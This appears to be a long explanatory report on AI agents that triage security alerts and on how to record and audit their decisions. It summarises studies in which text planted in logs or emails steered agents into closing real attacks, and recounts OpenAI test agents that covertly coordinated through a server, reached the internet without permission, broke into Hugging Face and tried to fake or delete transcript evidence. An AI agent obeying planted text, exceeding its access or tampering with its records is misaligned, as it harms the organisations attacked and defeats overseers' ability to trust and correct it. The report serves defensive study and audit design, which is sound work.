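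In those runs, Gemini 4 still wrongly closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but each attack had set off at least one other alert that stayed open. In three fresh runs, the model's closures left four attacks with no open alert. The result supports limiting in advance what a model may close, and also shows how much a SOC gains when one attack sets off several alerts.

These are one author's results on simulated data, with far more attacks than a real company of that size would face. Canale also ran Gemini 4 at a low reasoning setting, so it might do better with more computation.

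*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence from tests of eleven models on 25 security investigations and 135 alerts for triage. Recent models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 clearly outperformed earlier ones, especially on the more complex tasks, though the researchers still see a lot of room for improvement. But each alert in the triage test came with a file of the relevant network traffic, so the agent had to interpret the evidence but didn't have to find it in the company's logs. Progress on that task may not carry over to ALERT-BENCH, where the agents did worst when their own searches found nothing.

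A newer or larger model is not necessarily safer. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five openly available models on the 300-alert subset. With Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters), AIDA had the same error counts as with GPT-4.1. With GPT-OSS (120 billion), it missed 21 of the 54 attack alerts, and with Llama 3.1 (8 billion), it missed 49. A SOC that changes the model behind its agent cannot assume the old error rates still apply.

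### Cases that the agent cannot settle

The agents in ALERT-BENCH had to choose between escalating and closing. Some systems also let the model mark a case as uncertain, and the consequences depend on where those cases go.

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested a system that chose searches from a short list, summarised the results and gave a verdict, all in separate steps. The verdict could be "uncertain" for alerts that a human should look at. They invented a single vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", and paired it with half an hour of server logs recorded either during an attack or in a quiet period. They ran four small models 100 times on each set of logs.

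Retrieving evidence clearly helped. With the attack logs, no model called the activity benign in more than 4 of its 100 runs. Without the searches, when models saw only the alert and some overall counts, the results varied widely. Google's Gemma 3 called the attack benign every time, Alibaba's Qwen3 did so in 35 runs, and GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time. The paper's text describes all the models as calling the attack benign at this stage, which does not match its own table.

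GPT-5-mini recognised the attack in all 100 runs, but it also answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs with the harmless logs, so an analyst would still have to read every alert. The 4% error rate is hard to compare with the 40% in ALERT-BENCH, because running one case 100 times shows how consistently a model answers that case. The case was also fairly easy, with 286 failed logins for a single user.

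*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends each alert to one or more specialised agents, each with checks for a particular kind of activity, such as an unusual login or a new user account. A final agent combines the findings, and the system escalates the alert if any specialist recommends it. That rule is cautious, but the system labels an alert with too little evidence "undetermined" and classes it as non-actionable, together with false positives and expected behaviour. If a SOC closes every non-actionable alert, it will close the undetermined ones along with those found to be harmless.

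CORTEX has the advantage of drawing on several thousand real investigations from working SOCs. Its reported false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent that used the same tools, and its F1 score for alerts that needed action was 0.78, compared with 0.66. It took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single agent took 45 seconds. Four of the seven authors work for the security company Fluency Security, so this is partly a vendor's account of its own design.

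The published results do not include a false-negative rate, although the paper lists recall among its measures. An F1 score of 0.78 could come from a system that misses no attacks but raises many false alarms, or from one that raises no false alarms but misses 36% of the alerts that need action. The false-positive rate does not resolve this ambiguity, because the paper defines it in terms of wrong "non-actionable" verdicts, which would normally mean missed attacks, but discusses it as a measure of false alarms.

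### Text that an attacker has planted

Attackers write some of what a triage agent reads. An email under investigation contains the sender's words, and many log entries include text from outside the company. An attacker can plant text there to influence a language model that reads it later, which is called prompt injection. Wei and colleagues named it as a weakness of systems like CORTEX in 2025, and two studies from 2026 have measured how often it works.

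Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each, with planted text in the logs and emails. The models could isolate computers, block internet domains and reset user accounts. The most effective kind of planted text swayed GPT-5.2's actions in 25% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 20%, and Gemini 3's and DeepSeek 3.2's in 15%. Cruder attempts worked in at most 7% of cases. These rates show that planted text can steer an agent, but they don't measure how often it would hide an attack, because Barnes measured wrong actions rather than wrongly closed incidents.

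Canale measured closures directly, using a second model as an attacker that could see each verdict and try again. Even without planted text, Gemini 4 closed 4 of the 28 attacks that the attacker could target. With planted text, it closed 17% of the others at the first attempt, and up to three more attempts did not raise that figure. A smaller Gemini model closed 22% at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Intruders can rarely see a SOC's verdicts, so the first-attempt figures are probably closer to what a SOC would face.

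Limiting which alerts the model could close reduced these rates but did not eliminate the problem. When Gemini 4 could close an alert only at high confidence and below a set risk score, the share fell from 17% to 8%. In the more cautious pipeline, the attacker tried to get Gemini 4 to close alerts for seven attacks and succeeded for two. Both attacks remained visible because each had set off another alert that the planted text could not reach.

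## Choosing which decisions must be recorded

Wrongly closing an alert rarely looks like a mistake at the time, so a SOC has to choose in advance which kinds of decisions to record. It helps to ask whether somebody can undo the decision, how many people or systems it affects, and whether anyone will look at it again if it is wrong.

The answers below are typical, but local facts can change them. For example, disabling an account may affect everyone, rather than one employee, if the payroll software uses it.

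| Decision | Can somebody undo it? | What does it touch? | Will anyone look again if it is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | Yes | One alert | Rarely |
| Merge an alert into an existing case | Yes | One alert, which then shares the fate of the case | Only if somebody rereads the case |
| Downgrade an alert to a lower priority | Yes | One alert | Only if analysts reach the bottom of the queue |
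| Silence a detection rule, fully or in part | Yes | Every future alert of that kind | Hardly ever, because no alert appears |
| Stop searching | Yes, while the logs still exist | One investigation | Yes if the agent escalates, rarely if it closes |
| Isolate a computer | Yes, apart from the lost work | The computer and everyone who relies on it | Yes, because users complain |
| Disable an account | Yes, apart from the lost work | One person, or every service that uses the account | Yes, because users complain |
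| Delete mail | Only if a copy remains | One mailbox or thousands | Sometimes, but recipients may not know the message existed |
| Declare an incident | Yes | Responders, managers and sometimes the whole company | Yes, at once |
| Stand down (end a response or put systems back into service) | Yes, but evidence may have gone | Every system in the incident | Rarely, until the next alert |
| Notify outsiders | No | Customers, regulators or the police | Yes, because they ask questions |

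Undoing a decision does not always undo its effect. An analyst can easily reopen a wrongly closed alert, but the intruder has had the days in between to act. Nobody complains about this kind of mistake, whereas the owner of a wrongly disabled account usually complains within hours.

### Why closing an alert and silencing a rule score high

Published schemes for controlling agents tend to focus on the damage an action could do. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes software that ranks defensive actions by containment, business disruption and cost. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), another design for a SOC agent, a human always makes the final decision on high-stakes, irreversible network changes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a general framework for agents, calls for stronger safeguards as actions become harder to reverse. None of these criteria would flag a wrongly closed alert, because closing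 an alert disrupts nothing, costs almost nothing and is easy to reverse.

SACR's *AI SOC Technoscope Series* (2026), a market analysis that draws on interviews with 20 practitioners and briefings from 23 vendors, recommends deciding action by action what software may do. A SOC might let it quarantine confirmed malicious mail under a fixed policy, require approval before it isolates a computer, and let it only give advice about administrators' accounts. SACR also thinks that organisations can often trust a system to close clearly understood cases. But the agent itself judges which cases are clear. The agents in ALERT-BENCH closed many real attack alerts, and in a working SOC nobody would have had a particular reason to reopen them.

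Merging or downgrading an alert can have the same effect as closing it. Suppose an agent merges the alert from the invented sign-in case into an open case about an employee who is travelling. When an analyst confirms the trip and closes that case, the alert is closed too, and nobody investigates the account takeover. A SOC can also downgrade a whole rule. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes a SOC that treats some 9,000 of its roughly 290,000 detection rules as informational, partly because they raise so many false alarms. Its analysts use alerts from those rules only to hunt for threats or to support an investigation that another alert has started.

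Silencing a rule has an even wider effect. People usually do it by adding an exclusion, a condition under which the rule no longer raises an alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. In one case from 2021, a maintainer edited a rule meant to detect password theft from a Windows process. The only change to the file was a single program name added to a list of exceptions, and the rule ignored that program from then on.

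Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Maintainers were no more likely to withdraw an exclusion when its rule was the only one in the collection that covered an attack technique. For 64.1% of the exclusions that name a file path, an attacker without special rights could get a program excluded just by giving it a suitable name.

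When the researchers checked a sample of the flagged changes by hand, about 83% were real exclusions, so the counts are approximate. An exclusion that lasts may also be a good one, and a SOC that reviews its own rules on a schedule may do better than a public collection. Still, the figures give little evidence that people go back to check. Dhananjeyan and U's explanation is that the person facing the noise adds the exclusion, but nobody is responsible for removing it.

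A silenced rule also leaves no record of what it misses. Without an alert, no agent starts work, so the audit trail contains no searches or verdict to review. The only evidence is the change to the rule. Nelson and colleagues ask organisations to assess the risk of exceptions, and to record and track them. They also recommend tuning monitoring to reduce both false positives and false negatives. The SOC's figures will show fewer false positives the same day an exclusion is added, but they won't show any attacks it hides.

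The same reasoning applies to fixed rules that close alerts automatically, such as the sign-in query that Elastic published. Whoever writes such a rule decides thousands of future cases at once. AI agents may soon write these rules, since SACR reports that newer products write and tune detection rules as well as investigate alerts.

### Three levels of record

Decisions fall into three levels, depending on the answers to the three questions. The last column applies these levels to the sign-in case, including some decisions that nobody made in that case.

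| Level | When it applies | Decisions | In the sign-in case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace only | The step changes nothing outside the investigation and leaves the alert in front of somebody | Run a search; escalate; stop searching and then escalate | The three searches and the escalation at 02:24 |
| Decision record | The decision ends scrutiny of one alert, or starts something that people will see and can call off | Close, merge or downgrade an alert; quarantine one message; declare an incident | Closing the alert, if the agent had done so; declaring an incident |
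| Decision record plus prior human approval | A mistake could not be undone, would cut people off from a system, would carry over to future alerts, or would end a response | Silence a rule; isolate a computer; disable an account; delete mail; stand down; notify outsiders | Disabling the finance account; warning customers about false invoices; excluding the new address from the sign-in rule |

At the upper levels, stopping a search gets no separate record because it belongs in the record of whatever follows. If the agent had closed the sign-in alert after search 3, the closure record would have to include the fact that the agent stopped searching after an empty result from a late log.

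The table's rules are more lenient for starting a response than for ending one. If an agent wrongly declares an incident, responders gather, look at the evidence and call it off, but wrongly standing down sends home the people most likely to notice the mistake.

Closures need a record but no prior approval, mainly because there are so many that approving each one would use up much of the time the agents save. Checking a sample afterwards takes less time, although it leaves some mistakes uncorrected for a while.

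*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* concludes that the research does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical SOC work. It also describes schemes that match the human's role to how critical the task is. A SOC that wants more caution can require more human oversight for its most important systems. For example, an agent may close an alert about a meeting-room screen but need approval to close one about the server that controls everyone's logins.

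### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI describes what its staff saw and decided in the preceding weeks. The case shows how a decision can fail to reach people who might have weighed it differently. It has no bearing on how accurately agents judge alerts, because the report attributes these decisions to people, not to AI triage.

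In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a company software server as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In its account of that month, OpenAI names no decision that followed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

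The activity continued until the server failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI added further restrictions on 5 and 6 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or see the significance of the communication between agents. Testing resumed on 7 July.

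Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its part in it. A new internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face and stopped the ExploitGym tests.

Responders therefore knew about a message board on 27 June, but their leaders still did not know about it on 5 July. Leaders who saw only a compromised server had good reason to repair it. If they had also known that agents in separate runs were passing each other information, they might have asked whether the tests should restart at all. Both the advice to let the test continue and the restart on 7 July belong at the highest level in the table because each ended or held back a response.

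A written record would have needed to reach whoever approved the restart, not just the on-call team. Both events involved the same server, so linking the July incident to earlier decisions about that server could have revealed the June advice.

In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams, one of the security advisory firm's experts, calls OpenAI's failure to add enough monitoring once it knew that agents were exploiting the server "nothing short of negligence". Williams based his judgment on a published timeline and already knew the outcome. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

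IANS recommends setting thresholds in advance for when an agent's odd behaviour becomes an incident. OpenAI is similarly developing triggers, graded by severity, that will require staff to escalate certain behaviour, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between runs. It also intends to specify which teams must take part in a response and clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

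OpenAI aims for its monitoring software to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. If the teams it pages cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the warning is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff let the test keep running because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule, being unsure would have been a reason to stop it.

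OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but staff had already received and investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July, so an earlier warning would have helped only if somebody had made a different decision.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had warned top executives months earlier about security during model tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. In the longer text that DT Next carried, an OpenAI spokesman says the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. Better escalation would not have changed the executives' answer, but a decision record would at least have let a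 later reviewer find the refusal, the reason for it and the name of the person responsible.

### The risk of burying what matters

Analysts already have more alerts than they can read, and a large store of records could become another queue that nobody finishes. Recording more data also does not necessarily make decisions easier to explain. SACR finds that many systems can show that an action began, but not why the system chose it, what evidence supported it or who authorised it.

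The three levels deal with this by separating what software stores from what people read. Suppose each of the 1,000 daily alerts in the invented SOC takes 25 tool calls, the average for a CLUE session. The traces then grow by 25,000 tool calls a day, which nobody needs to read until a question comes up. The agents close 890 alerts a day, and each closure produces a decision record that people can search for or sample. Only the decisions that need approval, say, 15 a day, interrupt anyone.

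The objection applies more strongly to the 890 records than to the traces. If the agent found nothing malicious in nearly every case, reviewers will soon stop opening the records. Some of the repetition is avoidable. When a fixed rule closes a hundred alerts, one full record for the rule and a short label on each closure are enough, because the reasoning is the same every time.

People often learn later which steps were important, so a SOC that saves storage by keeping only what seems important at the time can lose records it needs. In the sign-in case, discarding uneventful steps would have removed the empty result of search 3, which the investigator needed the next morning.

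## Recording what the agent did, completely and tamper-evidently

A later reader can rely on a trace only if the software recorded every relevant event (completeness) and nobody has changed the entries since (integrity). Integrity is easy to protect, but completeness takes more work because checking it requires a second record that the agent's own software does not write.

### The fields of a usable trace

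The software should record each step as it happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compliance guidance also favours this over reconstructing the record afterwards. The table lists what a trace needs, using the invented sign-in case as an example.

| Field | In the sign-in case | What a reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The full alert as the agent received it at 02:20 | Whether the agent overlooked a fact or never had it |
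| Versions | The model, its instructions (the prompt) and the search tools | Which other cases the same faulty version handled |
| Identity | The read-only account that ran the searches | What the agent had permission to see |
| Tool call | Each search with all its arguments | Whether the agent looked in the right log, account and hours |
| Result | Everything the search returned | What the agent knew at the time |
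| Status | Completed, failed or timed out | Whether the agent found nothing or was unable to look |
| Time | When each step ran, and how up to date the log was | Whether a late log explains an empty result |
| Shared identifier | One case number in the trace, the ticket, the approval and the logs of other systems | Which search led to which action |

The table below shows four lines of that trace, shortened. It leaves out the alert, the versions, the account and the case number because they stay the same throughout the investigation.

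| Line | Time | Tool call and arguments | Status | Result | Log complete up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:21 | Sign-in history: finance account, previous 90 days | Completed | Working hours only, two familiar addresses | 02:20 |
| 2 | 02:22 | Mailbox settings: finance account | Completed | One rule, forwarding "invoice" messages to an outside address | Live reading |
| 3 | 02:23 | Mail activity: finance account, from 02:14 | Completed | 0 records | 01:43 |
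| 4 | 02:24 | Give verdict | Completed | Escalate as suspected account takeover | Not applicable |

The last column of line 3 records the mail log delay that caused search 3 to return no results. Software can automatically mark any empty result where the log stops before the search period ends. It can find where the log stops by querying the SIEM for the log's newest entry across all accounts.

Some models also produce reasoning text before they act. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves this text out of its logging design, arguing that it varies between models and versions, raises privacy concerns, and may be text that a provider's contract forbids storing. The design records the tool call the model proposed and, in a separate field, the command that actually ran. The two can differ, for instance if a safety rule narrows a search before it reaches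 the SIEM. A SOC allowed to keep the reasoning text may still want it as a source of leads, although it does not prove why the agent reached its verdict.

Separate fields also make a trace easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in an artificial log and looked for the one entry in which a safety rule had checked a destructive command. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on the right field returned just that entry. The researchers chose the questions themselves and compared their design with plain text logs. A SIEM already splits many logs into fields, so most SOCs would gain less than this comparison suggests.

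### Existing formats for traces

A SOC can use field names from OpenTelemetry, an open project for collecting performance and error data from software, which publishes conventions for generative AI. OpenTelemetry describes each operation in a span, and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span's name as the operation plus the model. OpenTelemetry also defines a message format in which each tool call has an identifier, a tool name and arguments. The result repeats the identifier, so a reader can match each result to its call even when an agent runs several searches at once.

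The conventions still have the status "Development", and their fields keep changing. According to a version history from the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.41 changed how software names the span for a tool call. A SOC that uses the conventions should therefore store their version number with each trace.

OpenTelemetry's fields mainly help developers find faults. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the fields identify the agent and its version, but not who authorised it to act or within what limits. A SOC has to add fields for the authoriser and the limits itself, as well as the field for how up to date a log was.

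Several drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, address audit more directly. Drafts are works in progress and lapse after about six months unless renewed. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the action type, the outcome and a trust level. The format links entries with hashes and, for privacy, can store hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the text. For search 3, such a hash could confirm that a saved copy of the result was genuine, but nobody could recover the result from the hash alone.

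*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) covers the links between systems. An earlier version of that draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), was meant to let a reader reconstruct the whole chain from a user's request to the action, including any agents that passed the task on. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defined a format for the conversation, but that version expired in August 2026.

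An IETF working group is also drafting an identity system for AI agents that requires tamper-evident audit records with seven minimum fields. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that these fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A SOC that recorded only the minimum could show that an agent had asked to disable an account, but not which account.

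### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the most common one for this purpose, always gives the same 64 characters for the same data. Any change to the data gives a different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. A hash chain calculates the hash of each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

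h_i = SHA-256(h_(i−1), i, record_i)

Here i is the entry's number, record_i is its content, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses this construction to log decisions about what an agent may do. The software must write each record in one fixed format before hashing it. Otherwise, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) explains, two systems may store the same event with slightly different characters and get different hashes.

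Suppose the three searches in the sign-in case form a chain, and somebody later changes entry 2 to hide the forwarding rule. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only familiar addresses | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | "One forwarding rule", changed to "no forwarding rules" | a94d | 31f0 |
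| 3 | No mail records | e052 | 88b7 |

Anyone who checks the chain recalculates each hash and compares it with the stored one. Entry 2 now gives 31f0, but the log still holds a94d, so the check fails there. If the editor replaces a94d with 31f0, the check fails at entry 3 instead. Entry 3 is unchanged, but its stored hash was calculated using a94d.

An administrator with full access to the log can then replace e052 with 88b7. The whole chain then passes verification, because the formula is public and needs no secret. In a real log, a short program could recalculate the hashes of thousands of later entries in moments.

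The defence, known as anchoring, is to give the latest hash to someone the administrator does not control. If an outside party received e052 at 02:23, the rewritten chain, which ends in 88b7, will not match. The outside party learns nothing about the case from the hash, whether it receives four characters or all 64. Kodathala says that without such an anchor, his log would not reveal a complete rewrite by someone with privileged access.

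Anchoring protects only the entries already in the log when the software sends its hash to an outside system. An administrator can still rewrite newer entries undetected. If an agent produces one event per second and the software sends a hash after every 100 events, up to 100 seconds of activity remain exposed. The hash also can't restore the original text, so the SOC needs a copy of the log on another system.

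Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer of protection adds. They altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, one at a time. A plain hash chain detected nine of the ten edits but missed the one to the final event, because there was no later entry to check it against. They closed this gap by sealing the log in batches of 100 events. Each batch has a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of its events in pairs until a single hash remains. An auditor can use the tree to confirm that an event belongs to a batch without seeing the other 99. Detecting a second, internally consistent version of the log required anchoring.

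The account the agent runs under should not have permission to change the log. Brömme reports that outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts.

### Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never added to it. Zhao proves this by examining what it takes to check a claim such as "an analyst approved every account that our agent disabled in September". Before anyone reads a record, the claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching one of three verdicts.

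The claim that the agent never disabled an account without approval is contradicted if the records establish even one case where it did. Establishing that an approval was absent requires a complete approval log for the period. The claim is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every disabled account, and each one had approval. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

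Zhao's proof compares two possible histories that leave the same records. Suppose the agent's log lists twelve disabled accounts, all with approval. In the first history, the agent disabled only those twelve. In the second, it also disabled a thirteenth without approval, and its software wrote no entry. The log and its hashes are identical in both, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signing or anchoring the log makes no difference, because the thirteenth action was never logged.

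An independent record can distinguish the two histories. The company's directory, the system that manages its accounts, keeps its own log of changes. If that log shows that the agent disabled thirteen accounts and a complete approval log covers only twelve, the two logs contradict the claim.

The proof assumes that the outside systems keep accurate records and that the agent's team may leave actions out but never invents them. Zhao illustrates the method with constructed records and has not tested it in practice. In one example, a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log lists three. The extra email does not prove that the log is incomplete, because a person may have sent it from the same account. An agent in a SOC therefore needs an account that nobody else uses, or the independent record cannot show who acted.

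### The experiment with 28 false records

Zhao also cites *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose experiment on coding agents found the same weakness in working software. Each agent runs inside a harness, the software that calls tools for the model and also records the run.

The researchers added a hash chain to the record of a harness called aider, then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the harness calculated the hashes after falsifying the content.

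A second log, kept by a separate program that the harness could not control, exposed all 28. The program recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process that started, and every file that changed. The researchers compared this log with the harness's own record, counting anything missing from the harness's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention.

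That was the easiest of their tests, since they knew what they had falsified. In a stricter one, they fixed all the rules for the comparison before the runs, and it caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented entries raised no false alarms among 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with the rules the researchers had set in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Adding exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself reduced this to one. A SOC should expect to do similar tuning for each type of log.

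The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. If the model requested several tool calls in one reply, or used an argument that the harness did not accept, the harness refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. The remaining record looked complete. In a SOC, the same fault would hide searches that an agent had tried to run.

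Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second log. When three people read each record and the majority decided, they noticed 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the genuine ones. One AI reader noticed 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the genuine ones. The agent frameworks that most developers start from don't provide a second log either. Dai and colleagues examined 16 of them, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

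The tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to a SOC. Also, if the harness shows the model the same false result that it writes in its record, the outside log of their conversation will contain the falsehood too, so that log can't expose it. When the researchers changed failed software tests into passes, the model's side of the outside log was wrong, but the process log had captured the real outcome and exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

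### Independent records in a SOC

A SOC already has several systems that could serve as a second log, if the agent has no permission to change them.

| What the trace should contain | Independent record to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Every alert sent to the agent | The SIEM's own list of alerts |
| Every search | The SIEM's log of queries |
| Every account disabled or computer isolated | The change log of the directory or the tool that isolates computers |
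| Every closed alert | The history in the ticketing system |
| Everything the model read and wrote | A log kept between the agent's software and the model, or the provider's own copy |

Comparing the number of alerts with the number of traces is a good start. If the SIEM sent 1,000 alerts in a day and there are only 998 traces, two investigations left no record. A log of queries usually shows that a search ran but not what it returned. The agent's software passed on the empty result of search 3 before the model gave its verdict, so to check that result, the SOC would need a log of what reached the model.

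*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for multi-agent systems, lets a reader detect some omissions without comparing whole logs. Separate components record each model call, tool call and message between agents, and number the entries in order, so a missing entry leaves a gap. If a gateway has numbered 25 tool calls and the trace lacks number 17, a reader can tell that a call is missing, though not what it was. The numbering has to come from outside the agent's software, which could otherwise skip an event and give its number to the next one. Actions that bypass these components are not numbered, so their omission leaves no gap.

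### What different designs cost and prove

The designs in the table solve different parts of the problem, and a SOC can combine them. The overhead figures come from the researchers who built each system.

| Design | What it can prove | What it misses | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Nobody changed or deleted a stored entry during a set period | Events that never reached the storage | No figure; mainly storage |
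| aiAuthZ | What a separate gateway allowed or refused, and for which user | Actions that bypass the gateway | At most 0.03 milliseconds per decision |
| Agent Flight Recorder, without anchoring | Nobody edited, deleted or reordered the sealed entries | Unrecorded events, and a complete rewrite | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
| Agent Flight Recorder, anchored on a blockchain | The same, to an outsider who does not trust the operator | Unrecorded events | About $2.30 more per 100,000 events |
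| A log outside the harness, as in *Hearsay* | What the harness left out or invented | Whatever does not pass through the monitored points | 1.1 to 2.8 times the size of the original records |

aiAuthZ runs on a separate machine and checks each tool call before it takes effect. Its log therefore shows what the agent had permission to do. By default the gateway does not carry out the call itself, so the log does not prove that an allowed action actually followed. Kodathala also found that when two agent systems kept their built-in tools, the model used those and never went through the gateway. The strongest remedy he proposes is to keep all passwords and access keys on the gateway. In a SOC, the agent would then have no direct way to reach the SIEM or the directory.

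In the invented SOC with 25,000 tool calls a day, Agent Flight Recorder would need just over a second of computing time and about 13 megabytes of storage to record a day's calls, although long search results would add to that. Anchoring would cost around 57 cents a day on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and about $1,700 a day on Ethereum itself. These prices combine measurements on a test network with assumed fees, so they could change a good deal.

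*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) recommends making only the most important records tamper-evident, because stronger evidence means keeping more data for longer. Brömme would anchor actions such as approvals and privilege changes individually, and routine events in batches. The cost is 57 cents a day, which is no reason to leave routine searches out of the batches, though privacy may be a reason to store less of the searches' content.

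Most SOCs don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who designed their system around one, say that a hash chain and write-once storage are enough for internal audit. For two organisations that can agree in advance on an outside timestamping service, using that service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A company and its security provider, for example, could name one in their contract. A blockchain becomes useful when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust.

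Anchoring shows only that a particular record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, as Brömme explains. An intruder who controls the logging software can still replace the real event with a harmless one and anchor the replacement.

### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

Traces contain personal data, such as an employee's sign-in times and the contents of emails and Slack messages. The SOC may later have to delete this data. Deleting the whole entry would break the hash chain, because the next entry's hash depends on it.

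The usual solution is to encrypt the content and store it outside the chain. The chained entry holds only the content's hash and basic facts such as the time, event type and decision. To delete the content, the SOC destroys the encryption key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. The chained entry doesn't change, so the chain still passes its check. aiAuthZ also erases the encrypted content and records the deletion in a new chain entry.

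Deleting a record by destroying its key works only if nobody can recalculate that key. Agent Flight Recorder calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who holds the batch key can recreate an event's key after it is destroyed. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the SOC must destroy or replace the batch key. But their formula calculates the batch key from a master secret, so anyone who holds that secret can recreate the batch key too. Using a separate random key for each case avoids this problem and lets the SOC delete one case without losing the others in the batch.

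The remaining hash can also reveal deleted content. If that content was only an email address, somebody could hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, and encrypting that value along with the content. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies European data protection law. The answer depends partly on what the remaining data reveals.

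Destroying a key also destroys evidence. In the sign-in case, the chain would still show that search 3 ran at 02:23, but nobody could prove that it returned nothing. A SOC should therefore block deletion while a case is open or in dispute. When it does delete data, it must also delete the copies in its independent records, because a log of everything the model read contains a second copy of the employee's messages.

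## Writing a decision record that a person can check

A complete, unaltered trace is still hard to use. At 02:25 the analyst on duty has a few minutes to decide whether to lock an employee out. If each of the 25 tool calls in an average CLUE session returns a dozen log entries, the trace is 300 lines long. The line that matters most may contain only "0 records" and look no more important than the others.

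A reader can check a sentence in a model-written summary only if it points to a line in the trace, because a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one.

SOC staff complained about unclear reports by human analysts too. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 people from eight organisations who write, review or approve such reports. Participants said many reports list facts without stating whether the alert was real, how urgent it was, or why the analyst thought so. One participant had to investigate again because reports often listed only internet addresses. Participants also said reports often don't explain how the analyst ruled out other explanations.

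### A template for the sign-in case

The template below has seven fields. The entries show what the agent could honestly write at 02:25. Line numbers refer to the trace in the previous section.

| Field | Entry at 02:25 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Treat the 02:14 sign-in to the finance account as a suspected takeover and propose disabling the account. |
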